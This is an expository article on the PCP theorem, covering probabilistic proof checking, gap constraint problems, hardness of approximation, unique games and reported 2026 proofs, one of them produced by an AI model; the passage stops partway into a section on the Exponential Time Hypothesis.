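# The PCP theorem and checking a proof by reading only a few bits

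## What it means to check a proof by reading a few bits

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof written in a format that lets a checker read only a few randomly chosen bits and still have a good chance of catching a false claim. The PCP theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and randomness different problems need. By the theorem, every claim with a short conventional proof also has a proof in this format that is not vastly longer. Six computer scientists proved the theorem in 1992. Its best-known use is showing that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

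Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* compares checking a proof to checking a very long restaurant bill. Normally a diner who doubts the total has to add up every line. According to the theorem, the restaurant could always lay the bill out differently, so that a few glances would probably expose a wrong total. The new layout is necessary because one wrong line among thousands can make the total wrong, and a few glances at an ordinary bill would probably miss it.

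### A formula and its witness

The standard example is a problem called 3-SAT. It concerns formulas whose variables can each be true (1) or false (0), such as this one:

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄) and (x₁ or not x₂ or x₄)

Each bracket is a clause, and a clause holds if at least one of its three entries is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables makes every clause hold. For this formula, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0, or 1010 for short, does so, as anyone can confirm by substituting the values. Flipping the third bit gives 1000, which makes the second clause fail while the other three still hold.

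The string 1010 is a witness, an ordinary short proof of the claim "this formula is satisfiable". The procedure that substitutes the values and checks each clause is a verifier, and whoever supplies the string is the prover. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers can be checked this way. The verifier must run in time polynomial in the length n of the claim (at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³), accept at least one string of polynomial length when the answer is yes, and reject every string when the answer is no.

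The PCP theorem concerns only checking a witness. Finding one seems much harder, though nobody has proved that it is. Whether it is harder is the P versus NP question, which Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, still counted in November among the problems that AI has not solved.

A method for checking assignments to 3-SAT formulas is also a method for checking formal proofs in general. As Madhu Sudan explains in the review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, for any mathematical assertion and any length N, one can write a 3-SAT formula, of size polynomial in N, that is satisfiable exactly when the assertion has a formal proof of length at most N.

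The obvious way to read fewer bits is to pick one clause at random and look up only its three variables. This exposes a false witness if the assignment breaks that clause, but an assignment may break very few clauses even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Take three variables and write down all eight clauses that use each of them once, one clause for every pattern of "not"s. Any assignment breaks exactly one of the eight, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and the random check catches a false witness one time in eight. Now add 999,992 clauses about other variables that can all be satisfied together. The formula is still unsatisfiable, but a prover can supply an assignment that breaks only one clause in a million, and the check will almost always miss it.

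### The definition and the theorem

*Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998) defines a class of questions, usually written PCP[r, q], for each number r of random bits (coin tosses) and each number q of queries. A query is one position of the proof that the verifier reads. Both r and q may grow with n. The verifier first reads the whole claim and its r coin tosses, and from these alone it computes q positions in the proof. Then it reads those positions, computes some more, and accepts or rejects. Such a verifier is called non-adaptive because it chooses all the positions before reading any of them, so no query can depend on the answer to an earlier one.

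A question belongs to PCP[r, q] if some polynomial-time verifier of this kind meets two conditions, which Arora and Barak, in *Computational Complexity*, state as follows:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, then whatever string the prover writes as a proof, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 1/2.

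The probabilities are taken only over the verifier's coin tosses. Harsha and Sridharan (2007), in *Lecture 2*, give the general version, with completeness c in place of 1 and soundness error s in place of 1/2. They also allow the proof to use an alphabet other than {0, 1}. The alphabet size matters when comparing query counts, because a single query returns eight bits if the alphabet has 256 symbols.

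The soundness condition covers every possible string, so the prover's skill and the time it spends make no difference. The condition applies only to false claims. If the claim is true but the proof is flawed, the definition allows the verifier to accept or reject. A PCP verifier therefore tests whether the claim is true and need not find every error in the proof.

The theorem itself fits on one line:

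NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]

The left side is the class of all questions with short, quickly checkable witnesses. On the right, O(log n) means the number of coin tosses is at most a constant times the logarithm of n, so doubling the length of the claim adds only a constant number of tosses. O(1) means the number of queries stays below a fixed constant however long the claim is. *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, by Arora, Lund and colleagues, gives a version in which the same number of queries, q, works for every question in NP.

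The equality combines two inclusions. The easy one is that every problem in the class on the right is in NP. An ordinary verifier can take the whole PCP as its witness and try every possible outcome of the coin flips, since there are only polynomially many. The hard one is that every problem in NP has such a proof, and proving this takes up most of the theory.

Without randomness, a verifier that read three bits would always read the same three positions for a given claim. One could then find out whether any proof would satisfy it by trying the eight ways of filling them in. This would give every problem in NP a fast algorithm, so P would equal NP.

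The proof stays short because the verifier tosses only logarithmically many coins. With r tosses it has 2^r possible runs, and it reads at most q positions in each, so it reads at most q·2^r positions across all runs. The prover can leave out the rest. If q = 10 and the verifier tosses 3·log₂ n coins, then 2^r = n³, and the useful part of the proof has at most 10n³ positions, which is polynomial in n. For a claim of 1,024 bits, that means 30 tosses and about eleven billion positions. A verifier that tossed n coins for the same claim would have 2^1024 possible runs, a number with 309 digits, and no one could write down a proof that long. There is little room to use fewer coins, because Arora and Safra showed that if coins and queries could both grow more slowly than log n for every question in NP, P would equal NP.

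### The conditions in the definition

Popular summaries of the PCP theorem tend to mention the constant number of queries and leave out the rest of the definition. Four of the definition's conditions matter whenever someone applies the theorem outside complexity theory.

The claim has to be a formal object, such as a formula or a graph, and the verifier reads all of it. Arora and colleagues state that they count only the bits read from the proof, not the input. In 3-SAT, a formula with a million clauses over 250,000 variables takes some 57 million bits to write down, at 19 bits per literal, while its witness is 250,000 bits long. A verifier that skipped the witness entirely would save less than half a percent of its reading. The saving would seem larger for a mathematical theorem, since a one-line statement may need a thousand-page proof, but Arora and Barak attach to the statement a row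 of 1s as long as the longest proof allowed, which makes the formal claim at least as long as the proof.

The verifier reads only a constant number of bits of the proof, but its total running time is polynomial in n. It also has to read the claim, do arithmetic on it and work out which positions to query. Arora and Safra point out that a verifier in this model needs at least linear time just to read its input. Earlier researchers got below linear time only by supplying the claim itself in an error-correcting code. The definition allows a verifier to take longer to decide which positions to query than it would take to read the whole original witness.

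The proof must also be complete before the verifier tosses its coins. Arora and Safra describe it as an array of bits, and the prover cannot revise an entry after learning which entries the verifier will read. For the eight-clause formula, the random-clause check rejects a written assignment one time in eight. Suppose instead that the prover could hear which clause the verifier had picked before giving values for its three variables. Seven of the eight possible answers satisfy the clause, so the prover could give one of those and pass every time, although the formula is unsatisfiable. Its answers for different clauses would contradict each other, but without a written proof it would not have to keep them consistent. The prover can also cheat if it can predict the coins, because it can then write a proof that is good only where the verifier will look.

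The last condition is that the prover must write the proof in the special format, because the few-bit guarantee applies only to proofs in that format. A verifier that samples three bits of the plain assignment 1010 is just doing the random-clause check, with the same weakness. Converting a proof to the special format is mechanical. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, work with a different NP problem, colouring the vertices of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. They give about a page of pseudocode for an honest prover that starts from a correct colouring and produces the whole PCP in polynomial time. They have also implemented the prover and verifier in Python, and the proof has been formalised in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof).

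The honest prover needs a colouring to start from. The theorem does not make finding one easier, so a prover without a colouring has to do the same search as it would without the theorem. The theory assumes unlimited computing power only for a cheating prover, where the assumption makes the guarantee stronger.

### Lowering the error by repetition

A verifier with a soundness error of 1/2 may accept a false claim with probability up to 1/2. To reduce this error, we can run the verifier repeatedly on the same proof with fresh coins, and accept only if every run accepts. Because the proof cannot change between runs and the coins are independent, the probabilities multiply. Harsha and Sridharan state the general rule that if one run uses r coins and q queries, k repetitions turn a soundness error of s into s^k, using kr coins and kq queries. Starting from 1/2, seven runs accept a false claim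 with probability at most 1/128, which is under 1%. Twenty runs reduce this to 1/1,048,576, less than one in a million. If each run makes ten queries, twenty runs read at most 200 positions, and this limit stays the same for a claim a thousand times as long. A correct proof of a true claim still passes every run with certainty. The proof does not get longer, because all the runs use the same one.

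These figures bound the probability, over the verifier's coin flips, that it accepts a false claim. They do not give the probability that an accepted claim is true, which also depends on how likely the claim was to be true before the check. If nearly all the submitted claims are false, a larger share of the accepted ones will be false than if most were true.

Because the check is so easy to repeat, the exact constant in the definition hardly matters. Amireddy and colleagues prove only that their verifier rejects a false claim with at least some constant probability γ > 0. If γ were as small as one in ten thousand, about 6,900 runs would bring the soundness error down to 1/2, regardless of the claim's length.

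The random-clause check has no such constant. On the padded formula with a million clauses, it needs about 693,000 runs to reach an error of 1/2, and with ten million clauses it needs ten times as many. Repetition alone therefore cannot turn an ordinary witness into a PCP. The claim must first be restated so that, if it is false, every attempted proof fails at least a fixed fraction of the checks.

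## Writing the claim as constraints and creating a gap

The padded formula has one broken clause in a million, so 1,000 random draws find it about 0.1% of the time. Finding it with 99% probability takes about 4.6 million draws, more than four times the number of clauses, so reading the whole assignment would be less work.

Now suppose that every assignment breaks at least 1% of a formula's clauses. Each random draw then misses the broken clauses with probability at most 0.99, so the chance that 459 draws all miss is at most 0.99^459, just under 1%. The verifier reads at most 1,377 bits, however many clauses the formula has. In general, if every assignment breaks at least a fraction ε of the clauses, about 4.6/ε draws are enough to find a broken clause with 99% probability.

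For 3-SAT with three different variables in each clause, ε can be at most 1/8. A random assignment breaks each clause with probability 1/8, so it breaks an eighth of the clauses on average, and some assignment must break no more than that. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (Harsha and Charikar, 2010) gives this argument. The eight-clause formula has ε exactly equal to 1/8, and 35 draws would be enough for a formula like that.

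### Constraint problems with a gap

In a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), a condition on a few variables can take any form, not just that of a clause. *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) defines a constraint as a list of q variables together with the set of value combinations that satisfy it. The values come from a fixed alphabet, which need not be {0, 1}. Colouring a graph with three colours is an example. Each vertex is a variable with three possible values, and each edge is a constraint that six of the nine possible pairs satisfy.

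Dinur measures how far a system of constraints is from being satisfiable by the smallest fraction of constraints that an assignment can violate. This fraction is 0 if the system is satisfiable. Suppose four vertices are all joined to each other, and each must be given one of three colours so that joined vertices have different colours. Two vertices must share a colour, and the best colouring violates the constraint on only one of the six edges, so the fraction is 1/6.

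The gap version of a CSP fixes q and a constant ε > 0. Its input is a system of constraints, with the promise that either some assignment satisfies all of them or every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of them. The task is to decide which case holds. Systems in between, such as the padded formula when ε is 1%, break the promise, and an algorithm may give any answer on them. The gap version is therefore easier than the ordinary problem, so proving it hard is a stronger result.

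Hard here means NP-hard. Every question in NP must have a reduction, a polynomial-time translation that turns each true claim into a satisfiable system and each false claim into a system where every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of the constraints. The same ε must work for claims of every length.

The PCP theorem is equivalent to the statement that this gap problem is NP-hard for some constants q and ε > 0. Both directions of the equivalence have short proofs.

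### From a PCP to constraints

Assume the PCP theorem and take any question in NP. It has a verifier that tosses c·log₂ n coins on a claim of length n, for some constant c, and makes q queries. The reduction works as follows:

1. Introduce a 0/1 variable for every proof position that the verifier might read.
2. For each of the n^c possible outcomes of the coin tosses, run the verifier until it has chosen its q positions. These are the variables of one constraint.
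3. Give the verifier each of the 2^q possible answers in turn, and record which ones it accepts. These are the combinations that satisfy the constraint.

An assignment to the variables is now a proof string. All the coin outcomes are equally likely, so the fraction of constraints that an assignment violates equals the probability that the verifier rejects that proof. If the claim is true, some assignment violates no constraints, and if it is false, every assignment violates at least half of them, so the gap is 1/2. We can write the constraints down without having a proof or knowing whether the claim is true.

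With the earlier figures of thirty coin tosses and ten queries for a claim of 1,024 bits, the system has about 1.07 billion constraints, each with a table of 1,024 possible answers. The number of constraints, n^c, is polynomial in n, so the reduction takes polynomial time. The construction requires a non-adaptive verifier, because the coin tosses alone must determine which q variables belong to each constraint.

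### From constraints to a PCP

For the other half, assume that the gap problem with constants q and ε is NP-hard. Given a claim, the verifier runs the reduction to obtain a list of m constraints. The proof should be an assignment to their variables. The verifier picks one constraint at random, reads the values of its q variables, and accepts if they satisfy it.

A satisfying assignment always passes if the claim is true, while every assignment passes with probability at most 1 − ε if the claim is false. The reduction runs in polynomial time, so m is polynomial in n and picking a constraint takes only O(log n) coins. If m is not a power of two, the verifier can pad the list with constraints that always hold, which at worst halves the gap. Repetition reduces the soundness error to 1/2. With a gap of 1% and three bits per constraint, this takes 69 runs and 207 queries.

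The same argument works for larger alphabets, but the number of bits the verifier reads changes. *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Radhakrishnan and Sudan, 2006) uses constraints on two variables with 16 possible values each, so the verifier reads two symbols, or eight bits.

NP-hardness by itself guarantees only that a satisfying assignment exists when the claim is true. Arora and Barak point out that the reductions behind the PCP theorem also let an honest prover compute that assignment quickly from a witness.

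A reduction to a gap problem is therefore a proof format. Moshkovitz's *The Tale of the PCP Theorem* illustrates this with Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The proof assigns each node to a group, and the verifier picks a random link and checks that its ends are in different groups. The gap has to lie between two fractions of the links, both below 1, say X for true claims and Y for false ones, because it is easy to decide whether all the links can run between the groups. Once one node is placed in a group, the group of every node connected to it is determined. If a reduction sent true claims to networks where all the links can run between the groups, and false claims to other networks, P would equal NP. The resulting verifier has imperfect completeness, meaning that it may reject even the best proof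 of a true claim, with probability up to 1 − X.

### Converting constraints into 3-SAT clauses

The constraints from a PCP can have any form, but many hardness results start from 3-SAT. Arora and Barak convert these constraints into 3-SAT in two steps. The colouring constraint can illustrate both steps.

Two bits encode the colour of each vertex, with 00, 01 and 10 for the three colours and 11 for no colour. An edge constraint then concerns four bits, u₁u₂ for one vertex and v₁v₂ for the other. Six of the sixteen patterns are acceptable and ten are forbidden. The first step is to write one clause to rule out each forbidden pattern. For example, the pattern 0000 gives both vertices the colour 00, and the clause (u₁ or u₂ or v₁ or v₂) is false only for that pattern.

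This clause has four entries, one too many. The second step splits it in two with the help of a new variable y:

(u₁ or u₂ or y) and (not y or v₁ or v₂)

If u₁ or u₂ is 1, setting y = 0 satisfies both clauses. If v₁ or v₂ is 1, setting y = 1 satisfies both. If all four bits are 0, the left clause holds only for y = 1 and the right one only for y = 0, so one of them always fails.

Each edge becomes 20 clauses, so the graph with four vertices and six edges becomes a formula with 120 clauses. A colouring that fails on one edge violates one clause. Every assignment violates at least one clause, because the graph has no proper colouring. The gap therefore shrinks from 1/6 to 1/120.

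A constraint on q bits has at most 2^q forbidden patterns, and when q is at least 3, a clause with q entries splits into q − 2 clauses. Each violated constraint breaks at least one clause, so a gap of ε shrinks to no less than ε/((q − 2)·2^q). Arora and Barak use the looser bound ε/(q·2^q). The table compares how many bits a verifier reads to catch a false claim with 99% probability when it tests the original constraints and when it tests the clauses, starting from a gap of 1/2.

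| Bits per constraint (q) | Clauses per constraint, at most | Guaranteed gap after conversion | Bits read, testing constraints | Bits read, testing clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1/16 | 21 | 216 |
| 4 | 32 | 1/64 | 28 | 879 |
| 5 | 96 | 1/192 | 35 | 2,646 |
| 10 | 8,192 | 1/16,384 | 70 | 226,347 |

The loss is severe for ten-bit constraints, and converting them is unnecessary if the goal is only to check a proof. But the loss depends only on q, not on the length of the claim, so a constant gap stays constant. The PCP theorem therefore implies that, for some fixed ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas where every assignment breaks at least a fraction ε of the clauses. This form of the theorem applies to Max-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Conversely, this hardness result implies the PCP theorem, because a 3-SAT formula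 is already a CSP with q = 3.

### Why the standard reduction leaves no constant gap

All these conversions preserve a gap that already exists. One possible source of a gap is the reduction in the Cook–Levin theorem, which established in the early 1970s that 3-SAT is NP-hard. The reduction describes a run of an ordinary NP verifier as a grid, where each row holds the machine's state and memory at one time step. The formula's variables record the contents of each cell. Some clauses fix the claim in the top row, others make each cell follow from the few cells above it according to the machine's rules, and a final one requires the last row to show acceptance. An assignment that satisfies every clause is a full transcript of an accepting run, and no such run exists if the claim is false.

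A cheating prover can still satisfy every clause but one. It picks any string as the witness, runs the ordinary verifier on it, and records the run in the grid. The run ends in rejection, so only the acceptance clause fails. Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, notes that such an assignment is always easy to construct. A run of 1,000 steps on 1,000 memory cells has a million cells in its grid, so the broken clause is one among at least a million others. The fraction of broken clauses shrinks further as runs get longer.

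Adding a million copies of the acceptance clause does not fix this, because the prover can move the error. It could follow the rules up to the second-last row, then write a last row that shows acceptance but does not follow from the rules. This satisfies every copy and breaks only the few clauses about the final step. Copying all the clauses equally often does not help either, since the broken fraction stays the same. Arora makes a similar point about written proofs in *How NP Got a New Definition*, that repeating the erroneous line everywhere does not help because the prover can hand over a proof in which that line is not repeated.

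Every reduction to a CSP guarantees a very small gap. If no assignment satisfies all m constraints, each assignment violates at least a fraction 1/m of them. A verifier sampling constraints would still need about 4.6·m draws, which is no improvement on sampling an ordinary witness. The gap is also too small to establish much about approximation. As Radhakrishnan and Sudan observe for graph colouring, ordinary NP-completeness rules out a fast algorithm that always satisfies as many edges as possible (unless P = NP), but an algorithm that always falls one edge short might still exist.

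In 1988 Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis doubted that a reduction like Cook's could be made to produce a larger gap. Their reason, quoted by Arora and Barak, was that "computation is an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object", meaning that a tiny change can turn a rejecting run into an accepting one. According to Trevisan, further progress seemed to require a new model of computation for NP in which accepting runs would be very far from rejecting ones.

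## What the gap shows about approximate optimisation

The PCP theorem supplies the constant gap that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis doubted a reduction like Cook's could produce. The gap matters beyond proof checking because it limits how close a fast algorithm can come to the best solution of an optimisation problem.

### Approximation ratios

The ratio of an approximation algorithm compares the value it guarantees with the value of the best solution. In Moshkovitz's simple example for Max-Cut, the algorithm tosses a coin to assign each node to one of two groups. Each link then runs between the groups with probability 1/2, so on average half of all links do. The best division can have at most all the links running between its groups, so the ratio is at least 1/2.

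In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised the ratio to about 0.878. Their algorithm first places every node on a high-dimensional sphere, with linked nodes as far apart as possible, and then cuts the sphere in half with a random plane through its centre. If two linked nodes form an angle θ at the centre, the plane separates them with probability θ/π, while their link adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total that the algorithm maximises. The maximum total is at least the size of the best cut, because the algorithm could place that cut's two groups at opposite poles. For every angle, θ/π is at least about 0.878 times (1 − cos θ)/2, and the ratio between them is lowest near 134 degrees.

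For minimisation problems the ratio is above 1. Vertex Cover asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every link. One can build a cover by repeatedly picking an untouched link and adding both its ends. The picked links share no nodes, and any cover must contain at least one end of each, so the result is at most twice as large as necessary.

By the early 1990s, researchers could approximate the optimum as closely as they liked for some problems. For others, the approximation ratios of their best algorithms worsened as the inputs grew, and they could not tell whether better algorithms were impossible or just undiscovered.

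Unless P = NP, a gap limits how well a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate Max-3SAT. Suppose a reduction turns true claims into satisfiable 3-SAT formulas, and false claims into formulas where every assignment leaves at least 1% of the clauses unsatisfied. Suppose also that a polynomial-time algorithm for Max-3SAT has a ratio of 0.995. We could then decide a claim by translating it into a formula, running the algorithm and counting the clauses that its assignment satisfies. The count would be at least 99.5% if the claim is true and at most 99% if it is false. This would decide every problem in NP in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. The same argument excludes every ratio above 0.99. If the formulas from true claims are only guaranteed to have an assignment satisfying a fraction X of the clauses, and those from false claims allow at most a fraction Y, it excludes every ratio above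 Y/X.

The conclusion concerns the worst case, so an algorithm may still come much closer to the optimum on the formulas people need to solve.

### The clique reduction of 1991

Uriel Feige, Shafi Goldwasser, László Lovász, Shmuel Safra and Mario Szegedy found the connection between proof checking and approximation in 1991, a year before the PCP theorem. They applied it to cliques. A clique is a set of vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other, and the problem is to find the largest one. Their reduction turns a PCP verifier into a graph:

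1. For each outcome of the coin tosses, list every combination of answers that would make the verifier accept. Each outcome together with one such combination is an accepting view, and each accepting view becomes a vertex.
2. Join two vertices if their views are consistent, meaning that they agree on every proof position that both contain.

Two different views with the same coin tosses cover the same positions and disagree on at least one, so no edge joins them. A clique therefore contains at most one view for each coin outcome. Its views never contradict each other, so we can combine them into a single proof string, filling any unread positions with zeros. The verifier accepts this string on every coin outcome in the clique. Conversely, for any proof string, the views on which the verifier accepts it form a clique. With r coin tosses, the largest clique thus has 2^r·p vertices, where p is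 the highest acceptance probability of any proof.

The random-clause check on the eight-clause formula from earlier has eight coin outcomes, one per clause. Seven of the eight possible answers satisfy each clause, so the graph has 56 vertices. All the views cover the same three variables, so two of them are consistent only if they contain the same assignment. The graph therefore splits into eight separate cliques, one per assignment, with seven vertices each. A satisfiable formula with eight clauses would give a clique of eight.

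For a verifier that tosses r coins, makes q queries and has a soundness error of 1/2, the largest clique has 2^r vertices if the claim is true and at most half as many if it is false. The graph has at most 2^(r+q) vertices, which the PCP theorem makes polynomial in n, so finding a clique more than half as large as the largest one is NP-hard. With 30 coins and ten queries, the graph has up to 1.1 trillion vertices, and its largest clique has either 1.07 billion vertices or at most 537 million.

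Repeating the verifier strengthens the result. Seven runs reduce the soundness error to 1/128, and the new graph's size is at most the seventh power of the old bound, which is still polynomial. A polynomial-time algorithm that always found a clique at least a hundredth as large as the largest one would therefore imply P = NP. The same reasoning works for any constant ratio, however small. The result in the 1991 paper needed a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because the verifiers known then used more coins and queries and gave graphs of more than polynomial size.

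### Håstad's three-query verifier

Early gaps for Max-3SAT were tiny, so they ruled out only approximation ratios very close to 1. In 1997 Johan Håstad found the exact limit. His verifier reads three bits of the proof and checks only whether their sum is odd or even, with the coin tosses determining which it should be. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) states his theorem for equations on three distinct 0/1 variables, such as "x + y + z is odd". For every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1/2 + ε.

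Neither fraction can be improved. A random assignment satisfies half of the equations on average, so the lower fraction cannot fall below 1/2. The upper fraction cannot be exactly 1 unless P = NP, because Gaussian elimination, the usual method of solving linear equations, can quickly determine whether all the equations can be satisfied at once.

The limit for Max-3SAT follows if we write each equation as four clauses. The equation "x + y + z is odd" forbids the patterns 000, 011, 101 and 110, and one clause excludes each:

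(x or y or z) and (x or not y or not z) and (not x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)

An assignment that satisfies the equation satisfies all four clauses, and one that violates it breaks exactly one of them. With ε = 1%, a true claim has an assignment that violates at most 1% of the equations and so satisfies at least 99.75% of the clauses. For a false claim, every assignment violates at least 49% of the equations and so satisfies at most 87.75% of the clauses. This excludes approximation ratios above 0.880, and smaller values of ε bring the limit as close to 7/8 as we like. Håstad also proved, by a separate argument, that the same limit holds for fully satisfiable formulas.

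If every clause has three distinct variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. An algorithm can match this without randomness by setting the variables one at a time, always choosing a value that keeps the expected number of satisfied clauses from falling. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than this simple method, which makes little use of the formula's structure. The method needs the three-variable condition because a random assignment satisfies a one-variable clause only half the time.

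### Unique games

Håstad's methods did not give limits that match the best algorithms for every problem. Fei and colleagues list three well-known problems for which the best algorithm and the best NP-hardness result were still far apart before September 2026.

| Problem | Best polynomial-time algorithm | NP-hard before September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | ratio 0.878 | any ratio above 16/17, about 0.941 |
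| Vertex Cover | ratio 2 | any ratio below √2, about 1.414 |
| Colouring a 3-colourable graph with n vertices | slightly fewer than n^0.2 colours | 5 colours |

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a way to close these ranges. He started from label cover, a constraint problem on a network with two sides, where every link runs from one side to the other. Each node gets a label from a fixed alphabet, and each link is a constraint that allows only certain pairs of labels at its ends. The PCP theorem, combined with a method of lowering the error called parallel repetition, implies that for every ε > 0, however small, there is an alphabet size for which it is NP-hard to tell networks where all the constraints can hold at once from networks where at most a fraction ε can.

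In a unique game, each label at one end of a link is compatible with exactly one label at the other end. For example, the labels could be the numbers 0 to 99, with a required difference modulo 100 between the two labels on each link. Max-Cut is a unique game with two labels, where the ends of each link should have different labels.

If all the constraints of a unique game can hold, finding suitable labels is easy. As with Max-Cut, one node's label determines the labels of all the nodes connected to it, so trying each possible label for the first node is enough. This method stops working when even 1% of the constraints must fail. If the bad constraints are spread at random, a chain of 100 constraints avoids all of them only about 37% of the time, and nobody knows in advance which ones are bad.

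Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is that, for every ε > 0, there is an alphabet size for which it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can be satisfied at once from those where at most a fraction ε can. The alphabet must grow as ε shrinks, because random labels from an alphabet of 100 satisfy 1% of the constraints on average.

Moshkovitz reports that Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed in 2004 that the conjecture would make 0.878 the exact limit for Max-Cut. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this to all constraint satisfaction problems, showing that if the conjecture holds, semidefinite programming gives the best ratio for each one. Goemans and Williamson used this technique to place nodes on a sphere.

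Researchers disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. By 2018 a series of papers had proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games where half of the constraints can be satisfied from those where almost none can, which many regarded as halfway to proving the conjecture. The evidence against it included an algorithm that Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found in 2010, which solves the gap problem for unique games in much less than exponential time. A reduction from 3-SAT could still exist, but it would probably have to make the input much longer.

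### The proof of October 2026

An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and OpenAI published the proof on 6 October 2026. According to its abstract in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), for every fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games over a fixed alphabet. The reduction maps satisfiable formulas to games where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can be satisfied, and unsatisfiable formulas to games where at most a fraction δ can be. The proof comes with a complete formalisation in Lean. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) counts 475 files, which also include proofs of the PCP theorem and of Håstad's result on equations.

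According to Xie's survey, the main new idea is a "latent alphabet gadget". The construction uses long bit strings and a nonlinear rule that assigns a label to each string. The verifier's test adds random noise to a string. This rarely changes the label, so an honest proof passes almost every time. But any rich enough family of linear functions on the strings detects the noise with probability at least 1/8. This is enough to analyse false proofs with a theorem from the 2018 work, which previously gave only the halfway result. The length of the resulting game is a power of the formula's length, and the exponent grows like a tower of powers as the noise parameter shrinks. Xie notes that this growth is why the reduction does not conflict with the 2010 algorithm. The model arrived at the conjecture while working on a different prompt, about the limits of semidefinite programming, according to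 the published summary of its reasoning.

The release also has direct proofs for the best-known applications, starting from established results about PCPs and label cover without using the Unique Games theorem. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists proofs that any ratio above the Goemans–Williamson constant is NP-hard for Max-Cut and that any ratio below 2 is NP-hard for Vertex Cover, both even on simple unweighted graphs. A third proof excludes every constant ratio for Min-UnCut, which asks for a division with as few links as possible inside the groups. Earlier work had already derived the Max-Cut and Vertex Cover limits from the Unique Games conjecture, so there are now two routes to each.

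Lean could check the proof before any person understood it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. He quoted messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had to ask a model to piece together the gadget's basic guarantees from claims scattered through the text. She described the code at its centre as "some alien craziness", unlike the codes that people had tried.

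Better explanations followed. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reported on 18 October that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow had asked Anthropic's model Claude for a more readable version and received one. By 10 November Moshkovitz had recorded a talk on the proof, explaining how the new code improves on the two used in earlier attempts. So at least one specialist could explain the crucial step five weeks after the release, though that is far from the proof being common knowledge in the field.

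### Four-to-one games and colouring

The result in the third row of the table needed a different theorem. A reduction to colouring must turn true claims into graphs with a proper 3-colouring, where no edge fails. Unique games cannot provide this, because they are easy to solve when all their constraints can hold at once. Khot had therefore also conjectured hardness for d-to-1 games, where each label on one side goes with d labels on the other, and each of those d goes only with that label. When d is at least 2, one label no longer determines all the others, so true claims can correspond to games whose constraints can all hold at once.

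Yumou Fei, Dor Minzer and Shuo Wang at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved this conjecture for d = 4. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026), Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Fei and colleagues posted their paper three days later, more than three weeks before OpenAI released its proof. The mathematical ideas are their own, and they used AI only for polishing and proofreading.

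Their theorem implies that, for any fixed k, even a million, it is NP-hard to colour a 3-colourable graph with k colours. The best known algorithm uses nearly n^0.2 colours on a graph with n vertices, or about 100 for ten billion vertices if we ignore constants, so the theorem leaves open a wide range between a constant and a power of n. Fei and colleagues also show that, for any fixed δ > 0, it is NP-hard to tell 8-colourable graphs from graphs in which no set of mutually unconnected vertices contains even a fraction δ of the vertices. An 8-colourable graph always has such a set containing at least an eighth of the vertices, because one of its colours must cover that many.

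The proof had to avoid Håstad's equations, which the halfway result of 2018 starts from. Those equations are NP-hard only when a small fraction of them must fail, so the final game has the same limitation. Fei and colleagues start instead from quadratic equations, which are NP-hard even when all of them can hold. Their main testing tool handles only linear conditions, so they add a middle layer to the proof format that converts the quadratic equations into linear ones.

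OpenAI's release included a proof for 2-to-1 games that are fully satisfiable, which is a stronger result.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but not an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps. To get more precise bounds on running time, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) of 1999, which states that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. A stronger hypothesis, Gap-ETH, states that this many steps are not enough even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least some fixed fraction of the clauses unsatisfied.

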